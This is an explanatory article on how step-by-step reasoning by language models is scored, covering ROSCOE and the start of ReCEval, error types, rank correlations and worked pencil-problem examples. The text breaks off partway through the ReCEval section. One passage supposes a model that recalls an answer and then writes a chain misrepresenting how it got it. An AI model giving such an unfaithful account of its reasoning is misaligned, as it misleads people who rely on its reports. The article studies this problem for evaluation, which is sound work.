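# Metrics for scoring step-by-step reasoning in language models, and whether they track correctness

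## What a reasoning score measures and how it is tested

A reasoning score is a number that rates the steps a language model writes on its way to an answer, which together are called a reasoning chain. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to solve hard problems more often when they write out their working first. Engineers use reasoning scores to choose the best of several attempts at a problem and to train models to reason better. Someone who cannot check an answer directly can also use a score as a sign of whether the argument for it holds up.

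Human experts can also rate chains, but this is slow and expensive. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early set of automatic scores to replace human ratings. It is an open question whether high scores on any such metric correlate with correct reasoning. "Correct" can refer to the individual steps, the support the whole chain gives its answer, or the answer itself, and a score can track one of these while missing another.

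How to divide reasoning into steps is partly a choice. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) told three models to number their steps when solving physics problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) splits chains at blank lines. Ordinary chains then have from dozens to more than a hundred steps. In "thinking" mode, where models write long working before they reply, chains have from hundreds to more than a thousand. The choice matters for any score that works step by step. For example, "12 − 5 = 7, so 7 × 8 = 56" could be one step or two.

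### Why a correct answer is not enough

A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 5 boxes. How many pencils remain? The answer is 56. Here are four chains that a model might write.

| Chain | Steps as written | Is each step right? | Does the chain support its answer? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 − 5 = 7; 7 × 8 = 56 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 12 × 8 = 86; 5 × 8 = 40; 86 − 40 = 56 | No | No | Yes |
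| C | 12 − 5 = 7; 7 × 8 = 54 | No | No | No |
| D | The shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 5 boxes; 56 pencils remain | Nothing false | No | Yes |

Chain B contains two mistakes that cancel out. It gives the first product as 86 instead of 96, then gives 86 − 40 as 56 instead of 46. Chain D has no visible mistakes, but it shows no working. An examiner who marks only final answers gives A, B and D full marks and fails C, although C is closer to a sound solution than B is. Chains B and D are flawed successes, meaning that each has at least one wrong or unsupported step but still ends in the correct answer.

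Yeadon and colleagues list three ways a model can reach a correct answer without sound reasoning: a memorised item, a lucky guess, and an error whose effect cancels. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that memorisation comes in degrees. A model may have seen the exact test question in training and recall the answer, or it may have seen ten thousand questions of the same type and complete a familiar pattern with little problem-specific work. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which models often did not need their written steps. The researchers made models give a final answer without any steps and kept the likeliest candidates. These often included the correct answer, especially on problems where the written chain had jumped to the right result without deriving it.

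Flawed chains of reasoning often end in correct answers. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) found that 49.5% of the chains with an unsupported step did so, in a test set they had picked for difficulty. This may become less common as models improve, since *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between answer and chain correctness is smaller for the best and largest models.

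### Four criteria for a step

Researchers have used dozens of overlapping terms for what makes a step good. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) group these terms under four criteria, which are factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A step can fail more than one criterion at once.

Groundedness is the part of factuality that a reader can check against the question or any documents supplied with it. The step "The shop has 15 boxes" is ungrounded if the number in the question is 12. Factuality also covers outside knowledge, such as the number of items in a dozen. Fact-checking software can look up such trivia, but Lee and Hockenmaier consider checking subtle common sense an unsolved problem.

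Validity is whether a step follows correctly from the question and the earlier steps. In mathematics this mostly means accurate calculation and correct inference, so "7 × 8 = 54" is invalid. In everyday and factual reasoning, researchers usually require entailment, meaning that the earlier text must imply the step, but some accept any step that the earlier text does not contradict. If the earlier text doesn't mention the pencils' color, "The pencils are yellow" passes the looser test but fails the stricter one, so two "validity" scores can differ on the same step. Long chains are harder to judge because models try out ideas and drop them. Yeadon and colleagues told their annotators not to count an abandoned approach as an error, but to count any false claim made along the way.

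A step is coherent if everything it relies on has already appeared. If a chain opens with "7 × 8 = 56", that step is incoherent because nothing has introduced the 7. It can still be valid, since the arithmetic is correct and the question implies that 7 boxes remain. Shuffling the steps of a good chain produces many steps like this. Coherence is hard to judge because people disagree about what a writer may leave out. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which annotators of one dataset marked as necessary and annotators of another did not. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a coherence question after a pilot study because annotators gave the same answer in 92.2% of 103 judgements, which made the question almost uninformative.

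Utility is whether a step contributes to reaching the correct answer. "Half of 12 boxes is 6 boxes" is true and follows from the question, but it doesn't help answer it. Other researchers prefer the term "informativeness", which means nearly the same thing. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* rates steps for validity and for redundancy, the opposite of utility. One common way to measure utility is to check whether the step belongs to a known solution. Another is to have a model continue from the step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This second method requires the answer but saves the work of labeling individual steps. However, it can give false steps a high score, as it would in chain B if a model that has written "12 × 8 = 86" still usually finishes with 56. Lee and Hockenmaier name steps of this kind, wrong in logic and right in outcome, as the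 main reason why validity and utility differ.

Chain D is harder to classify. Its first line is grounded but useless. Its second line is true and follows from the question, so a strict logician could call it valid. The chain omits the 7, which is a fault of coherence, the criterion on which people agree least. Under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues, a plausible claim does not count as false merely because its justification is incomplete, so chain D would pass as free of error, although a teacher who asked pupils to show their working would fail it.

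### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Many papers also rate chains for faithfulness, a word with two meanings. Pham and colleagues distinguish context faithfulness, which is agreement with the source text, from process faithfulness, which is agreement with the process inside the model that produced the answer. The score that Golovneva and colleagues call "faithfulness" measures agreement with the source. Nwadike and colleagues use the process meaning. Their test is to change a step that should affect the result and see whether the model's answer changes too.

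A chain can have either kind of faithfulness without the other. If a model recalls 56 from its training data and then writes out chain A without using it to get the answer, the chain agrees with the question but misrepresents where the answer came from. If a model misreads 12 as 15 and actually computes 15 − 5 = 10 and 10 × 8 = 80, the chain reflects the process but contradicts the source. The terms "faithfulness to the source" and "faithfulness to the model's process" distinguish the two. Faithfulness to the source is close to groundedness, though Pham and colleagues also count a step as faithful if it follows by valid deduction from the source.

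A score computed from only the question and the chain can measure only the source meaning. Two models may write chain A word for word, one by working out the answer and the other by recalling it, and both must get the same score.

### The tools inside the scores

Most reasoning scores combine a handful of standard components. The simplest is the sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a sentence in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists v and w. As Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, sets it out, one multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both:

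cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine of two lists ranges from −1 to 1. It is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (8, −6). Embeddings from BERT, a widely used language model, work poorly for this comparison without extra training. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) describes a version of BERT with extra training that fixes the problem. To rate a step, a program embeds it and looks for the most similar sentence in the question. A high cosine shows that two sentences are about the same thing, but not that either is true.

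An entailment model reads two texts and classifies their relation. Given "The shop has 12 boxes and sells 5", it should label "7 boxes remain" as implied, "9 boxes remain" as contradicted, and "The pencils are yellow" as neutral. It outputs a probability for each label, so a score can use the probability of contradiction directly. These models are usually small networks that read both texts at once. Lee and Hockenmaier call this design a cross-encoder and warn that such networks are worse at language understanding than large models and can take in only short passages.

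Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the text, adjusted for length. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) with probability P, the perplexity is P to the power −1/N. Their chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of a language with three words (red, green and blue). A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each assigns that text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or 0.04096, so its perplexity is only 1.89. Low perplexity means that the text was predictable, so applying the metric to a chain of reasoning favors steps that resemble the model's training text, and a fluent false step can easily score better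 than an awkwardly worded true one.

A process reward model is trained on labeled steps and gives each new step a numerical score, without an explanation. It is usually a language model with a small added component that converts the model's internal state into a score. For chain C, it might return 0.97 for the subtraction and 0.08 for the multiplication. An outcome reward model gives the whole chain a single score. What a process reward model's scores measure depends on its training labels. A model trained on human judgments of whether steps are correct scores validity, while one trained on how often continuations succeed scores utility, even though both have the same name and design.

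A language-model judge is a general model instructed to rate a chain or find its errors, and it can explain its verdict. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), the judge is OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. It gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 on four equally weighted criteria, including internal consistency and freedom from detours, and cites evidence for each. It is instructed to judge only the written reasoning, without repairing gaps or taking a confident style as a sign of correctness. Chain D shows the need for this, since a capable judge can fill in the missing subtraction without noticing that the chain left it out. Nwadike and colleagues would use judges only where there is no mechanical check, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and would treat the judges' verdicts as weaker evidence.

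### From steps to a single score

A reference-based score compares a chain with a solution that a person has to write, while a reference-free score uses only the question and the chain. Reference-based scoring is less reliable when a problem can be solved well in more than one way. For example, "12 × 8 = 96, 5 × 8 = 40, 96 − 40 = 56" is a good answer to the pencil problem, but it shares little with chain A and would score badly against it. Process reward models fall between the two types because they need no reference solution when scoring but are trained on labelled steps. A scorer that is given the correct final answer, even without a full solution, is not reference-free either, since it can compare final answers without evaluating the reasoning.

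Step scores must be combined into a score for the whole chain. The obvious method is to average them, but this hides isolated errors. Suppose one ten-step chain has nine steps at 0.95 and one bad step at 0.10, while another has all ten steps at 0.80. The averages are 0.865 and 0.80, so the chain with the bad step scores higher. Scoring each chain by its worst step reverses the order, giving 0.10 and 0.80. Golovneva and colleagues use both methods in ROSCOE, and justify the worst-step rule for contradictions by arguing that one contradiction anywhere signals a failure of the whole argument. The worst-step rule is the better fit for measuring correctness, because a single false line invalidates a proof.

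The worst-step rule is more likely to reject a sound chain the longer the chain is. If a scorer wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently of one another, it rejects about 6% of sound three-step chains, 18% of sound ten-step chains and 87% of sound hundred-step chains. Yeadon and colleagues note this build-up of false alarms in the part of their study where a model judged one step at a time and a chain failed if the model objected to any step. Long chains may also contain errors that the model goes on to correct, as in "7 × 8 = 54. Wait, that is 56". The worst-step rule still fails these chains, and Lee and Hockenmaier observe that a single number per step does not distinguish repaired errors from unrepaired ones.

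### Testing the score itself

Testing a score is called meta-evaluation. Lee and Hockenmaier describe two general methods. The first compares the score with labels on steps or chains. The second uses the score to choose among several attempts at a problem, or as a reward in training, and measures whether final answers improve. Agreement with labels does not guarantee that a score will improve answers. Because the second method relies on answer accuracy, it is poorly suited to detecting correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

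Researchers can create labels by inserting errors on purpose. A program takes a correct chain and repeats a step, deletes one, or changes a number, so the researchers know which chains have a fault. This takes little work and leaves no room for dispute, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. They therefore collected 237 natural solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions, and had physicists and language models look for the errors. Annotators can disagree about natural errors. In the pilot study, where six annotators marked the same 18 chains, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the chain contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first wrong one. A scorer that matches the exact step half the time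 may therefore be doing about as well as a second physicist would.

Golovneva and colleagues measured how well a score matches the labels using Somers' D, a rank correlation from −1 to 1. When the labels only separate sound chains from flawed ones, Somers' D pairs every sound chain with every flawed one. A pair is in the right order if the sound chain has the higher score. Somers' D is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs.

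Suppose three sound chains score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and two flawed chains score 0.3 and 0.7. Pairing each sound chain with each flawed one gives six pairs. The sound chain scores higher in five of them and lower in one (0.5 against 0.7), so D = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Kendall's tau, a better-known rank correlation, handles this situation poorly. In its simplest form, it divides by all ten pairs that five chains can make, including the four pairs with the same label, which have no correct order. The example would get 4/10 = 0.4, and even a perfect ranking would get only 6/10 = 0.6. Somers' D corrects for this by dividing by that maximum, which again gives 0.4/0.6 = 0.67.

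D is easier to read as a share of pairs. If no scores tie and a share p of the pairs is in the right order, then 1 − p is in the wrong order, and D = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (1 + D)/2. A D of 0.36 therefore means that about 68% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Ties change this reading because a tied pair counts in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator. If the flawed chain at 0.7 scored 0.5 instead, it would tie with a sound chain, and D would be 5/6, or 0.83. The formula then gives 92%, although only 83% of the pairs are in the right order, because it counts each tie as half a correctly ordered pair.

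Somers' D depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't provide a threshold for accepting or rejecting a chain. For yes-or-no verdicts, Yeadon and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed chains that the scorer rejects and the share of sound chains that it accepts. In the example with no ties, a scorer that rejects every chain below 0.6 rejects one of the two flawed chains and accepts two of the three sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

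All of these figures depend on which chains are in the test. If every sound chain resembles A and every flawed one resembles C, a scorer that checks each line will order every pair correctly and get a D of 1, but so will one that ignores the steps, solves the problem itself and compares answers. Only chains like B and D can distinguish these two scorers. To find such chains, Yeadon and colleagues labelled the final answer and the first false step independently. Of their 237 solutions, 24 had a correct answer but a real error in the steps leading to it.

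## ROSCOE: scoring steps by similarity and contradiction

ROSCOE, which researchers at Meta AI released in December 2022, was the first broad suite of scores for reasoning chains that could work without a human-written reference solution. The automatic text metrics of the time came mostly from translation and summarisation, and they rated whole texts. Golovneva and colleagues wanted to score individual steps and show what kind of fault a chain has. Eleven of the suite's 18 metrics need no reference solution, and researchers still use these. For example, *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) uses ten ROSCOE scores to describe explanations written by language models.

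### Nine types of error

Golovneva and colleagues decided what the metrics should detect by reading reasoning chains written by GPT-3 and similar models and sorting the faults into nine types. The examples below apply their definitions to the pencil problem, in which a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 5 boxes.

| Error type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Faulty or odd language | "The shop have 12 boxes" |
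| Factuality | A detail differs from the question | "The shop sells 6 boxes" |
| Hallucination | Irrelevant or wrong information from outside the question | "The owner keeps 3 pencils" |
| Redundancy | True information that the answer does not need | "Half of 12 boxes is 6 boxes" |
| Repetition | A step paraphrases an earlier one | "12 − 5 = 7. So 7 boxes are left" |
| Missing step | The chain lacks something that the answer needs | Chain D, which goes straight to 56 |
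| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or do not follow | "7 boxes remain. The 9 remaining boxes hold 72 pencils" |
| Commonsense | The chain lacks general knowledge | "Selling boxes adds to the stock, so 12 + 5 = 17" |
| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong | "7 × 8 = 54" |

Factuality and hallucination errors are mostly failures of groundedness, redundancy and repetition are failures of informativeness, and arithmetic errors are failures of validity. "Coherency" covers both contradictions and steps that do not follow, so it mixes coherence with validity. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that many authors treat coherence as a kind of validity. Grammar does not affect whether the reasoning is correct.

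The metrics do not match this list one for one. ROSCOE has metrics called Hallucination, Redundancy, Commonsense and Missing Step, but all four need a reference solution. No metric in the suite redoes a calculation, so without a reference, an arithmetic error can lower a score only indirectly, for instance by making a step look less like the question.

### Four families of metrics

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is the best score. The first family, semantic alignment, starts from one number per step, the rescaled cosine with the most similar sentence of the question:

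alignment of a step = (1 + highest cosine with any sentence of the question) / 2

The rescaling maps cosines from the range −1 to 1 onto the range 0 to 1, so a step unrelated to the question, with a cosine of 0, still gets 0.5.

Faithfulness-Step is the average alignment over all the steps. Faithfulness-Token mixes in the same comparison for individual words. Informativeness-Step, or Info-Step, also runs the comparison in the opposite direction, to check whether the chain has made use of everything in the question:

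Info-Step = (average alignment of the steps with the question + average alignment of the question's sentences with the chain) / 2

Repetition-Token, also in this family, looks for pairs of steps with similar words.

The semantic similarity family compares larger pieces of text. Info-Chain embeds the entire chain and the entire question, takes their cosine and rescales it in the same way. Repetition-Step compares each step with all the earlier ones and keeps the closest match:

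Repetition-Step = (1 − highest cosine between any two steps) / 2

An exact copy of an earlier step has a cosine of 1 with the original, so it brings the score down to 0.

The logical inference family uses an entailment model. Self-Consistency looks for the worst conflict inside the chain:

Self-Consistency = 1 − highest probability that any step contradicts an earlier one

Source-Consistency does the same for conflicts between a step and a sentence of the question. Both metrics check only that steps don't contradict anything, which is the looser of the two definitions of validity, so a step unrelated to the earlier ones passes. "Self-consistency" is also the name of an unrelated method in which a model writes many chains and the most frequent answer is selected.

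The language coherence family measures fluency. Golovneva and colleagues compute perplexity with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and invert it so that predictable text scores high. Perplexity-Chain is 1 divided by the perplexity of the whole chain. Perplexity-Step is 1 divided by the average perplexity of the steps, each computed separately, so two steps with perplexities of 10 and 30 score 1/20, or 0.05. Grammar is the average probability a classifier gives each step of being acceptable English.

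### Two scores on the pencil problem

The cosines and probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose "12 − 5 = 7" in chain A has a cosine of 0.60 with the sentence about the boxes and 0.30 with "How many pencils remain?". Its alignment uses the higher cosine and is (1 + 0.60)/2 = 0.80. If the highest cosine for "7 × 8 = 56" is 0.50, its alignment is 0.75, and the chain's Faithfulness-Step score is (0.80 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775.

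Chain C differs from chain A in one number, 54 instead of 56. An embedding changes little when one number changes, so suppose the cosine of the second step falls to 0.49. That step's alignment becomes 0.745 and the chain scores 0.7725, almost the same as the correct chain's score. Chain D repeats the question's first sentence nearly word for word, so it would score higher than either.

Self-Consistency uses a contradiction probability for each pair of steps. Chains A and C have one pair each, so if the entailment model gives both pairs 0.02, both chains score 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Chain B, which contains two false calculations, has three pairs. If their probabilities are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, the highest one sets the score at 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The line "12 × 8 = 86" is false, but it doesn't contradict any other line in the chain because none gives a different value for 12 × 8.

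### Training the embeddings on damaged chains

How well these scores work depends on the embeddings, and Golovneva and colleagues trained their own. They started from SimCSE, an existing sentence-embedding model, and used seven datasets with human-written solutions. A program made damaged copies of the solutions, and each training example contained a question, its good solution and a damaged copy of that solution.

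Training moves the embedding of the question towards the good solution and away from the damaged one. For a question s, a good solution r and a damaged solution h, the method turns the cosines into a probability that r is the right match:

P(r) = e^(cos(s, r)/0.05) / (e^(cos(s, r)/0.05) + e^(cos(s, h)/0.05))

If both cosines are 0.80, P is 0.5. If the damaged solution has a cosine of 0.70 instead, P is 0.88. Dividing by 0.05 amplifies small differences between cosines. Training adjusts the model to raise P over many examples. The full calculation also includes the solutions to other questions in the denominator, so that the model learns to tell those apart too.

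On MATH, a dataset of competition problems, this training raised Info-Chain's Somers' D for detecting a replaced number from 0.078 to 0.698. For a replaced operation, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, it rose from 0.051 to 0.757. But the same rules created the errors in both the training and test chains, so these gains could mean that the embeddings now reflect sound reasoning, or only that they reflect patterns specific to these rules.

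### Results on inserted errors

For the first test, Golovneva and colleagues used twelve rules to damage half of the human-written solutions in six datasets. Eight of the rules work on any text: repeat a step, remove one, shuffle all the steps, swap two, negate one, insert a step from another chain, break the grammar, or replace a name. The other four shuffle or replace numbers and operations. The table gives the best Somers' D for the alignment and similarity families with the newly trained embeddings.

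| Dataset | Kind of problem | Semantic alignment | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQASC | Commonsense questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AQUA | Algebra word problems | 0.971 | 0.982 |
| EntailmentBank | Deduction from science facts | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.939 | 0.924 |
| ASDIV | One-step arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.857 |
| ProofWriter | Deduction from made-up rules | 0.763 | 0.624 |

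These results are far better than those of the older text metrics, none of which scored above 0.513 on any of the six datasets. But each entry is the best result over several metrics and all types of damage, and most of the top values come from duplicated steps. Repetition-Step always gives a chain with an exact copy a score of 0. On EQASC, the steps within an intact chain differ enough that no intact chain scores as low, which produces the perfect 1.000. A program that looked for identical lines could find these duplicates without embeddings.

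The 0.955 on EntailmentBank is more impressive, because it comes from Info-Chain on negated steps. One damaged chain, which includes the claim that a different moon phase "doesn't occur approximately once per week", scored 0.542, close to the lowest in the dataset. The metric can still miss a negation in the conclusion. Another chain scored 0.983 with the premise that hunting can reduce an animal population to zero and the conclusion that "the animal will not be extinct".

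Removed steps were much harder to detect, with a best result of 0.216 on MATH. On EQASC the two repetition metrics got −1.000, which means every chain with a step missing scored higher than every intact chain. Removing a step leaves fewer pairs of steps that could resemble each other, so these metrics give the incomplete chain a higher score. Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge that the reference-free metrics do not detect missing steps consistently.

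### Results on errors that models made themselves

For the second test, five expert annotators labelled chains written by language models. There were 210 chains for DROP (questions about a passage), 200 for GSM8K (school mathematics), 151 for ESNLI (whether one sentence implies another), 195 for CosmosQA and 209 for SemEval (both commonsense questions about short stories). GPT-3 wrote all of them except the GSM8K chains, which came from an earlier study. The annotators marked errors in each step and gave each chain an overall rating from 1 to 5. The metrics mostly track this rating less well than the single error type they track best.

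Golovneva and colleagues first tried anonymous crowd workers, whose labels were inaccurate even when pay averaged more than $30 an hour. They then turned to experts, who needed about two and a half minutes per chain. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed, so the metrics can't be compared with the level of agreement between humans.

The best reference-free results were 0.824 on DROP, 0.799 on ESNLI, 0.658 on CosmosQA, 0.638 on GSM8K and 0.535 on SemEval. These are lower than most of the results on inserted errors, but again better than those of the older metrics, the best of which got 0.256 on GSM8K.

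Even these figures overstate the suite's performance, because Golovneva and colleagues report the highest correlation in each dataset between any metric in a family and any of the nine error types. They also try three embedding models, which makes 207 combinations for GSM8K, and 0.638 is the highest correlation among them. They leave out correlations that are not significant at the 5% level, but about ten of the 207 combinations would pass that test by chance even if no metric tracked errors.

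The 0.638 measures how well Repetition-Step finds redundancy, which the annotators marked in 13 of the 200 chains. A value that high is unlikely to be due to chance. The next table shows the best significant result for each error type on GSM8K, with Somers' D converted into the share of pairs ranked in the right order.

| Error type | Chains with the error | Best metric | Somers' D | Pairs in the right order |
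|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81 | Repetition-Step | 0.354 | 68% |
| Commonsense | 58 | Repetition-Step | 0.275 | 64% |
| Coherency | 57 | Self-Consistency | 0.219 | 61% |
| Factuality | 56 | Self-Consistency | 0.345 | 67% |
| Redundancy | 13 | Repetition-Step | 0.638 | 82% |
| Hallucination | 8 | Repetition-Token | 0.500 | 75% |
| Arithmetic | 7 | Repetition-Step | 0.563 | 78% |
| Grammar | 4 | None significant | – | – |
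| Repetition | 2 | None significant | – | – |

The suite does worst on the errors that occur most often. For the four common types, the best metric orders 61% to 68% of pairs correctly, and a metric chosen in advance would probably do worse. Missing steps are the most common fault in all five datasets. The annotators found them in 396 of the 965 chains, or 41%.

The other headline figures have similar problems. All five come from repetition metrics, and four are for detecting redundancy. The fifth is the 0.799 on ESNLI, where Repetition-Token supposedly detects hallucination. Only four ESNLI chains contain a hallucination, so a different score for one of them could move D by as much as 0.5.

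A metric can also track an error in one dataset and have the opposite relationship to it in another. The same version of Repetition-Step scored 0.354 for missing steps on GSM8K and −0.501 on ESNLI. Similar-looking steps may have indicated weak work in GPT-era mathematics chains, but they don't indicate missing steps in general.

For most types of error on GSM8K, Perplexity-Chain usually gives the flawed chain the higher score. Its D is −0.354 for coherency errors and −0.408 for missing steps. Repetition is one way text can become worse but more predictable, because a model can easily predict a second copy of a sentence it has already read. Duplicating a step in EQASC usually raised the score, giving a D of −0.690.

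The training on damaged chains helped little with natural errors. On four of the five datasets, the best result came from an embedding model without that training. With the same embeddings, Info-Chain reached 0.698 for replaced numbers on MATH but only 0.121 for natural arithmetic errors on GSM8K. The comparison is rough because the problems differ and only seven GSM8K chains have arithmetic errors. But Info-Chain did no better on the more common error types, with 0.080 for factuality and 0.103 for coherency, and none of these results is statistically significant.

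Scores based on similarity to the question can miss a natural error when the chain leaves something out. In one GSM8K problem, Rory orders two sandwiches at $7.50 each, two bags of chips at $1.50 each and two cookies at $1.00 each. The chain adds up the price of only one of each and continues from $10 instead of $20. Every price in it comes from the question, and its Faithfulness-Token score of 0.801 is among the highest in the dataset. Across the dataset, Faithfulness-Step has a D of 0.014 for factuality errors, which is no better than guessing.

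### Thresholds that do not transfer

Filtering out bad chains requires a cut-off score as well as a good ranking. A cut-off can work well within a single dataset. On EntailmentBank, a cut-off of 0.92 on Info-Chain rejects 92% of the chains with a negated step and accepts 95% of the intact ones.

A cut-off that works on one dataset may be useless on another. Golovneva and colleagues compared Info-Chain scores for chains with and without repeated steps. A threshold of about 0.95 works well on EntailmentBank, but on EQASC it would mark almost every chain as damaged, including the intact ones. They found similar variation between datasets in other metrics, including the older ones.

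A metric can rank chains perfectly within each dataset and still have this problem. Suppose that in one dataset the intact chains score 0.97 and 0.98 and the damaged ones 0.90 and 0.93. In another, the intact chains score 0.80 and 0.85 and the damaged ones 0.60 and 0.70. Somers' D is 1 in each dataset. Pooling the eight chains puts the intact chains at 0.80 and 0.85 below the damaged ones at 0.90 and 0.93, so four of the 16 intact-damaged pairs are in the wrong order and D drops to 0.5.

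This happens because cosines depend on style and subject as well as on faults. EntailmentBank solutions reuse sentences from the question, so even a mediocre solution resembles the question. EQASC solutions bring in facts that the question does not mention. To set a cut-off for a new kind of problem, a user would need labelled chains of that kind, which removes much of the advantage of a label-free score. The drift matters less when choosing among several attempts at the same question, since they all share its style and subject.

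### Self-correction counted as contradiction

ROSCOE's chains were mostly a few sentences long. Current reasoning models write much longer ones, often with corrections along the way. Self-Consistency gives such chains low scores, and the formula shows why. Suppose a model makes the mistake in chain C and then catches it:

1. 12 − 5 = 7
2. 7 × 8 = 54
3. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, not 54

A good entailment model should assign a high contradiction probability to steps 2 and 3. With illustrative probabilities of 0.97 for that pair and 0.02 and 0.03 for the others, the score is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. Chain C, which stops at the wrong answer, scored 0.98, so this measure penalizes the model for correcting its mistake.

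Self-Consistency can only stay the same or drop as a chain gets longer, because each new step adds pairs to the comparison, and adding pairs cannot reduce the highest contradiction probability. A clear correction of an earlier step also lowers the score more than a vague one, because the entailment model gives a clear contradiction a higher probability. Proofs by contradiction are likely to have the same problem, since they assume a statement in order to refute it.

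Self-Consistency checks every pair of steps, so even without corrections, false alarms build up faster in long chains than under a rule that checks each step once. A chain of N steps has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten steps and 4,950 for a hundred.

A corrected mistake may be a sign that a chain's final answer is more likely to be wrong. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. Among chains for the same question, those that spent a smaller share of their length reviewing earlier work were more often correct. Failed attempts also influenced what the models tried next, even after they had backtracked. These findings could justify ranking a chain with a corrected mistake below one that never had the mistake, but Self-Consistency also ranks it below a chain that leaves the mistake uncorrected.

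### ROSCOE on newer models

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) applied ROSCOE to medical reasoning by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The researchers compared the original model with two versions they had trained further on medical problems. Faithfulness-Step averaged 0.781 for all three models, and Info-Step averaged 0.781 or 0.782. But GPT-4o judged that about 50% of the original model's steps agreed with medical textbooks, compared with over 60% for the trained versions.

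The metrics did not reflect an improvement of more than ten percentage points in factual accuracy. The study's explanation is that models often reason from their own knowledge or from earlier steps, so similarity to the question is a poor guide to whether a step is true. A false claim about a drug can resemble the question as closely as a true one. Averages over whole benchmarks could hide differences between individual chains, so the metrics may still help to choose among attempts at one question.

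Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) ran a larger test in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, using five models' reasoning about 8,600 political claims. Three of the models were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the others were a small Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A program then inserted up to six faults into each chain, drawn from 14 new kinds. Each added fault lowered the chain's quality level. Somers' D between this level and ROSCOE's scores was between 0.10 and 0.13 for the alignment and similarity families, between 0.01 and 0.05 for logical inference, and close to zero for language coherence.

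Nandi and colleagues conclude that ROSCOE depends on errors being of the kinds its designers had in mind. Their results support this but do not show how much of the drop it explains. Some drop was to be expected, because the new test gives one figure per family over a mixture of errors, while the original reported the best metric for the best error type. The researchers were also promoting their own score, which got between 0.24 and 0.29. A language-model judge got only 0.03 to 0.04 in the same test, so the inserted errors may be hard for other general scorers to detect too.

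They also asked three experts to rate 600 chains from four existing datasets. The average of ROSCOE's scores had a D of 0.21 with the ratings on ProofWriter and 0.09 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several facts to answer. On EntailmentBank and GSM8K, D was slightly below zero. These chains were meant to be high-quality examples, so the experts may have found little bad reasoning to mark down, and a narrow range of quality weakens any correlation.

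Frequent self-correction by the models would explain the near-zero results for logical inference, but the results don't prove that it happened. Nandi and colleagues prompted the models for orderly steps that end in a verdict, and such chains may contain fewer corrections than free-form thinking.

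## ReCEval: scoring steps by entailment and information

Most of ROSCOE's scores compare a step's wording with that of the question or other steps, so a false step with the right vocabulary can pass. *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) instead treats a reasoning chain as an informal proof of its answer and scores two properties. Correctness means each step's conclusion follows from the claims inside the step and does not conflict with the question or earlier conclusions, so it covers both validity and groundedness. Informativeness means each step adds something new that helps to reach the answer.

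ReCEval can score a reasoning chain without step labels or a human-written solution to the problem. But two of its four scores use a language model that Prasad and colleagues trained on human-written chains from the same dataset.

### Splitting a step into premises and a conclusion

One sentence often makes several claims, which Prasad and colleagues call reasoning content units. For example, "The shop has 12 boxes and sells 5, so 7 boxes remain" contains three units. The first two are premise units, and "7 boxes remain" is the conclusion unit.

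A program splits each step using a semantic role labeller, a model that finds each verb in a sentence along with its subject and object. The resulting pieces often overlap, so the program sorts them by length and keeps a set that don't overlap. It then takes the last piece as the conclusion, unless a word such as "because" or "since" shows that the order is reversed, as in "7 boxes remain because the shop sells 5 of its 12". A step such as "7 × 8 = 56" may be a single unit with no premises, which leaves nothing inside the step to check the conclusion against.

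### Correctness within a step

The strict version of this score uses an entailment model:

strict correctness of a step = probability that its premises imply its conclusion

A conclusion that is merely unrelated to the premises gets a low score, although it would pass ROSCOE's test for contradictions.

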